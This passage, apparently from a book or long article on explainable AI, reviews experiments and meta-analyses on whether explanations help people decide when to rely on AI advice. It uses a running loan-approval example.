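The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they met the model, then revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

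Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has a weight of advice of 0.75. The average weight was about the same whether people saw the simple formula or had the eight-input model with its weights hidden. But people who saw the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than those who saw it in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment, the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

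These results don't contradict the case of the asthma rule, where medical researchers found a dangerous pattern by examining a whole readable model before anyone used it. The apartment experiments tested members of the public judging one prediction after another, which is closer to how a busy loan officer works.

### Right and wrong advice

Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will raise their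 accuracy, whether or not it helps them understand.

Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online:

| Task | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 85% | 84% |
| Logic questions from the law school admission test | 67% | 65% |

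Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their scores. For beer reviews, people scored 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with them.

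On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

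The researchers also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Their accuracy on the reviews also didn't improve significantly when one of the researchers made better explanations by picking out the most convincing phrases by hand.

Cleo's approval shows how a true explanation can mislead an officer. The model approved her because her income is steady and her credit history is long. An officer who knows that credit history has no effect on repayment would spot the mistake, but one who thinks a long history is a good sign would find the approval more convincing after reading the explanation.

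### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with AI that doesn't generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that AI agents found and read. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means that people working with AI did better.

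| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| whichever was better, people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more on their performance alone when the AI gave an explanation. That may be a real change, since a language model can explain an answer in words and earlier systems mostly couldn't. But Bansal's team criticised this comparison because people can improve merely by deferring to a better AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

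The averages also combine very different cases. In the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent.

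### Satisfied but no wiser

Shymanski's team tested whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. Their 189 participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. They practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, then took a test of ten more without help. A third got no explanations during practice. Another third got "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no new information, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest got "actionable" explanations. For the same case, they were told that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

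| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| none | 2.87 years |
| placebic | 3.05 years |
| actionable | 2.52 years |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the program. The paper's summary slightly overstates the results in claiming that the actionable group significantly outperformed both other groups on objective measures. Compared with people given no explanations, the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses, but its errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073).

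In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people were willing to accept empty reasons for small requests. Asking to push in at a photocopier "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as giving a real reason. Eiband and colleagues later tested a program that recommended healthy choices and found that placebic explanations, which give no real information, raised trust as much as real ones did.

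People's satisfaction with an explanation may not match how well they perform with it, partly because they can judge whether it is clear and sounds relevant without using it. Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Satisfaction can also depend on how well people think they did. In the Social Security experiment, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session, whichever explanations they had received.

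Useful designs can be unpopular too. Buçinca and colleagues made some people commit to a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This slightly reduced over-reliance, but people liked such designs least, apparently because they took more effort. Kulesza's music listeners learned most from explanations that were both sound and complete, which also took the most effort. A lender that chose its explanations by a satisfaction survey might therefore reject the ones that work. The studies of contrastive explanations mostly asked people for their opinions, so they too may not show which explanations help.

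### When explanations have helped

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Finding the way out of a maze can take minutes, for example, but checking whether a marked path crosses a wall takes seconds. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for solving mazes and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Highlighted words in a beer review don't save time in this way, since anyone who wants to check them has to read the review anyway.

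Explanations also need to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added almost nothing to what they could learn by reading the text. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps.

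Even experts may not be able to use the explanations they are given. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, cites an experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning classified cases with or without SHAP scores. The scores confused them and didn't improve their results. Robbins also distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently from outputs they can't. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, but nobody can prove that a hiring program picked the best candidate, because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

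Even verifiable answers teach people nothing unless someone tells them the result. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and checked which experiments had told participants the correct answers as they went along. Only ten had. Among the results with explanations, the comparison with the better of people or AI alone came out like this:

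| | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany good advice. The pattern is suggestive, but the gain with feedback comes from only 24 results and may be zero. No experiment had directly compared feedback with no feedback. Bansal's participants learned the correct answer after every review but did just as well without explanations.

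A loan officer gets slow, incomplete feedback on her decisions. She may wait years to learn whether Cleo repaid, and she will never learn whether Ana would have, because Ana didn't get a loan.

### Evidence for and against

Miller came to doubt that explaining a recommendation was the right way to support someone who has to decide. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, without giving an answer. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster. This includes contrastive explanations, because they give reasons for the machine's answer and against every alternative.

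Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option and gives them a second problem to solve. A doctor trying to work out what is wrong with a patient now also has to work out why the machine made its recommendation. Miller would drop the recommendation and have the machine supply evidence for and against each option the doctor is considering, an approach he calls evaluative AI. It draws on research by the psychologist Gary Klein and others, who found that experts use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each.

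Miller recommends this for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. Ana isn't making the decision, so she would still need an explanation of why the model rejected her.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called the weight of evidence. For the question of whether an applicant will repay, the weight of one entry on the form is

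log [ share of repayers who have this entry ÷ share of non-repayers who have it ]

A ratio above 1 gives a positive weight, which counts towards repayment, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. An officer considering Cleo could take the ratios from records of who would repay, or compare the people the loan model approves with those it rejects:

| Cleo's entry | Ratio from repayment records | Ratio from the model's decisions |
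|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 | 5 |
| High debt | 0 | 0.56 |
| Long credit history | 1 | 1.67 |

In the repayment records, nobody with high debt repays, so the ratio is 0 and the applicant's credit history can't change the result. The model's decisions make her debt look like a mild drawback and her credit history look favourable. Showing the loan officer evidence instead of a recommendation therefore won't protect the officer if the evidence comes from a model with the same flaw.

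Experiments on showing people evidence instead of a recommendation have given mixed results. Le and colleagues found that people who saw evidence made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. However, those who saw evidence rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who saw a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), an experiment that included a group with no AI, found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants had to ask for the evidence and made little use of it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

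Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied both how many mistakes people make and what kind. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group worked without AI, and four had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Of those four, one saw only evidence and three saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the five groups.

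To separate skill from caution, the researchers used signal detection theory. H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Two people can be equally accurate and have very different thresholds. In this invented example, half the themes are real:

| | Real themes accepted | False themes accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Threshold |
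|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Lenient person | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

People without AI had a threshold of about 1.16 for accepting a theme. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so the explanation seems to have made people even more willing to accept a theme. People who saw only evidence had roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Knowing more about the task made participants better at it but didn't prevent the drop in their threshold.

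Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, which matters in work such as identifying criminal suspects, where a lower threshold means more false accusations. But on their figures, even people who saw recommendations with explanations had a threshold of about 0.8, which is much more cautious than a neutral judge's, so moving them towards neutral wasn't obviously harmful in this task. People took the most time with the evidence-only design, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation, but they weren't significantly more accurate.
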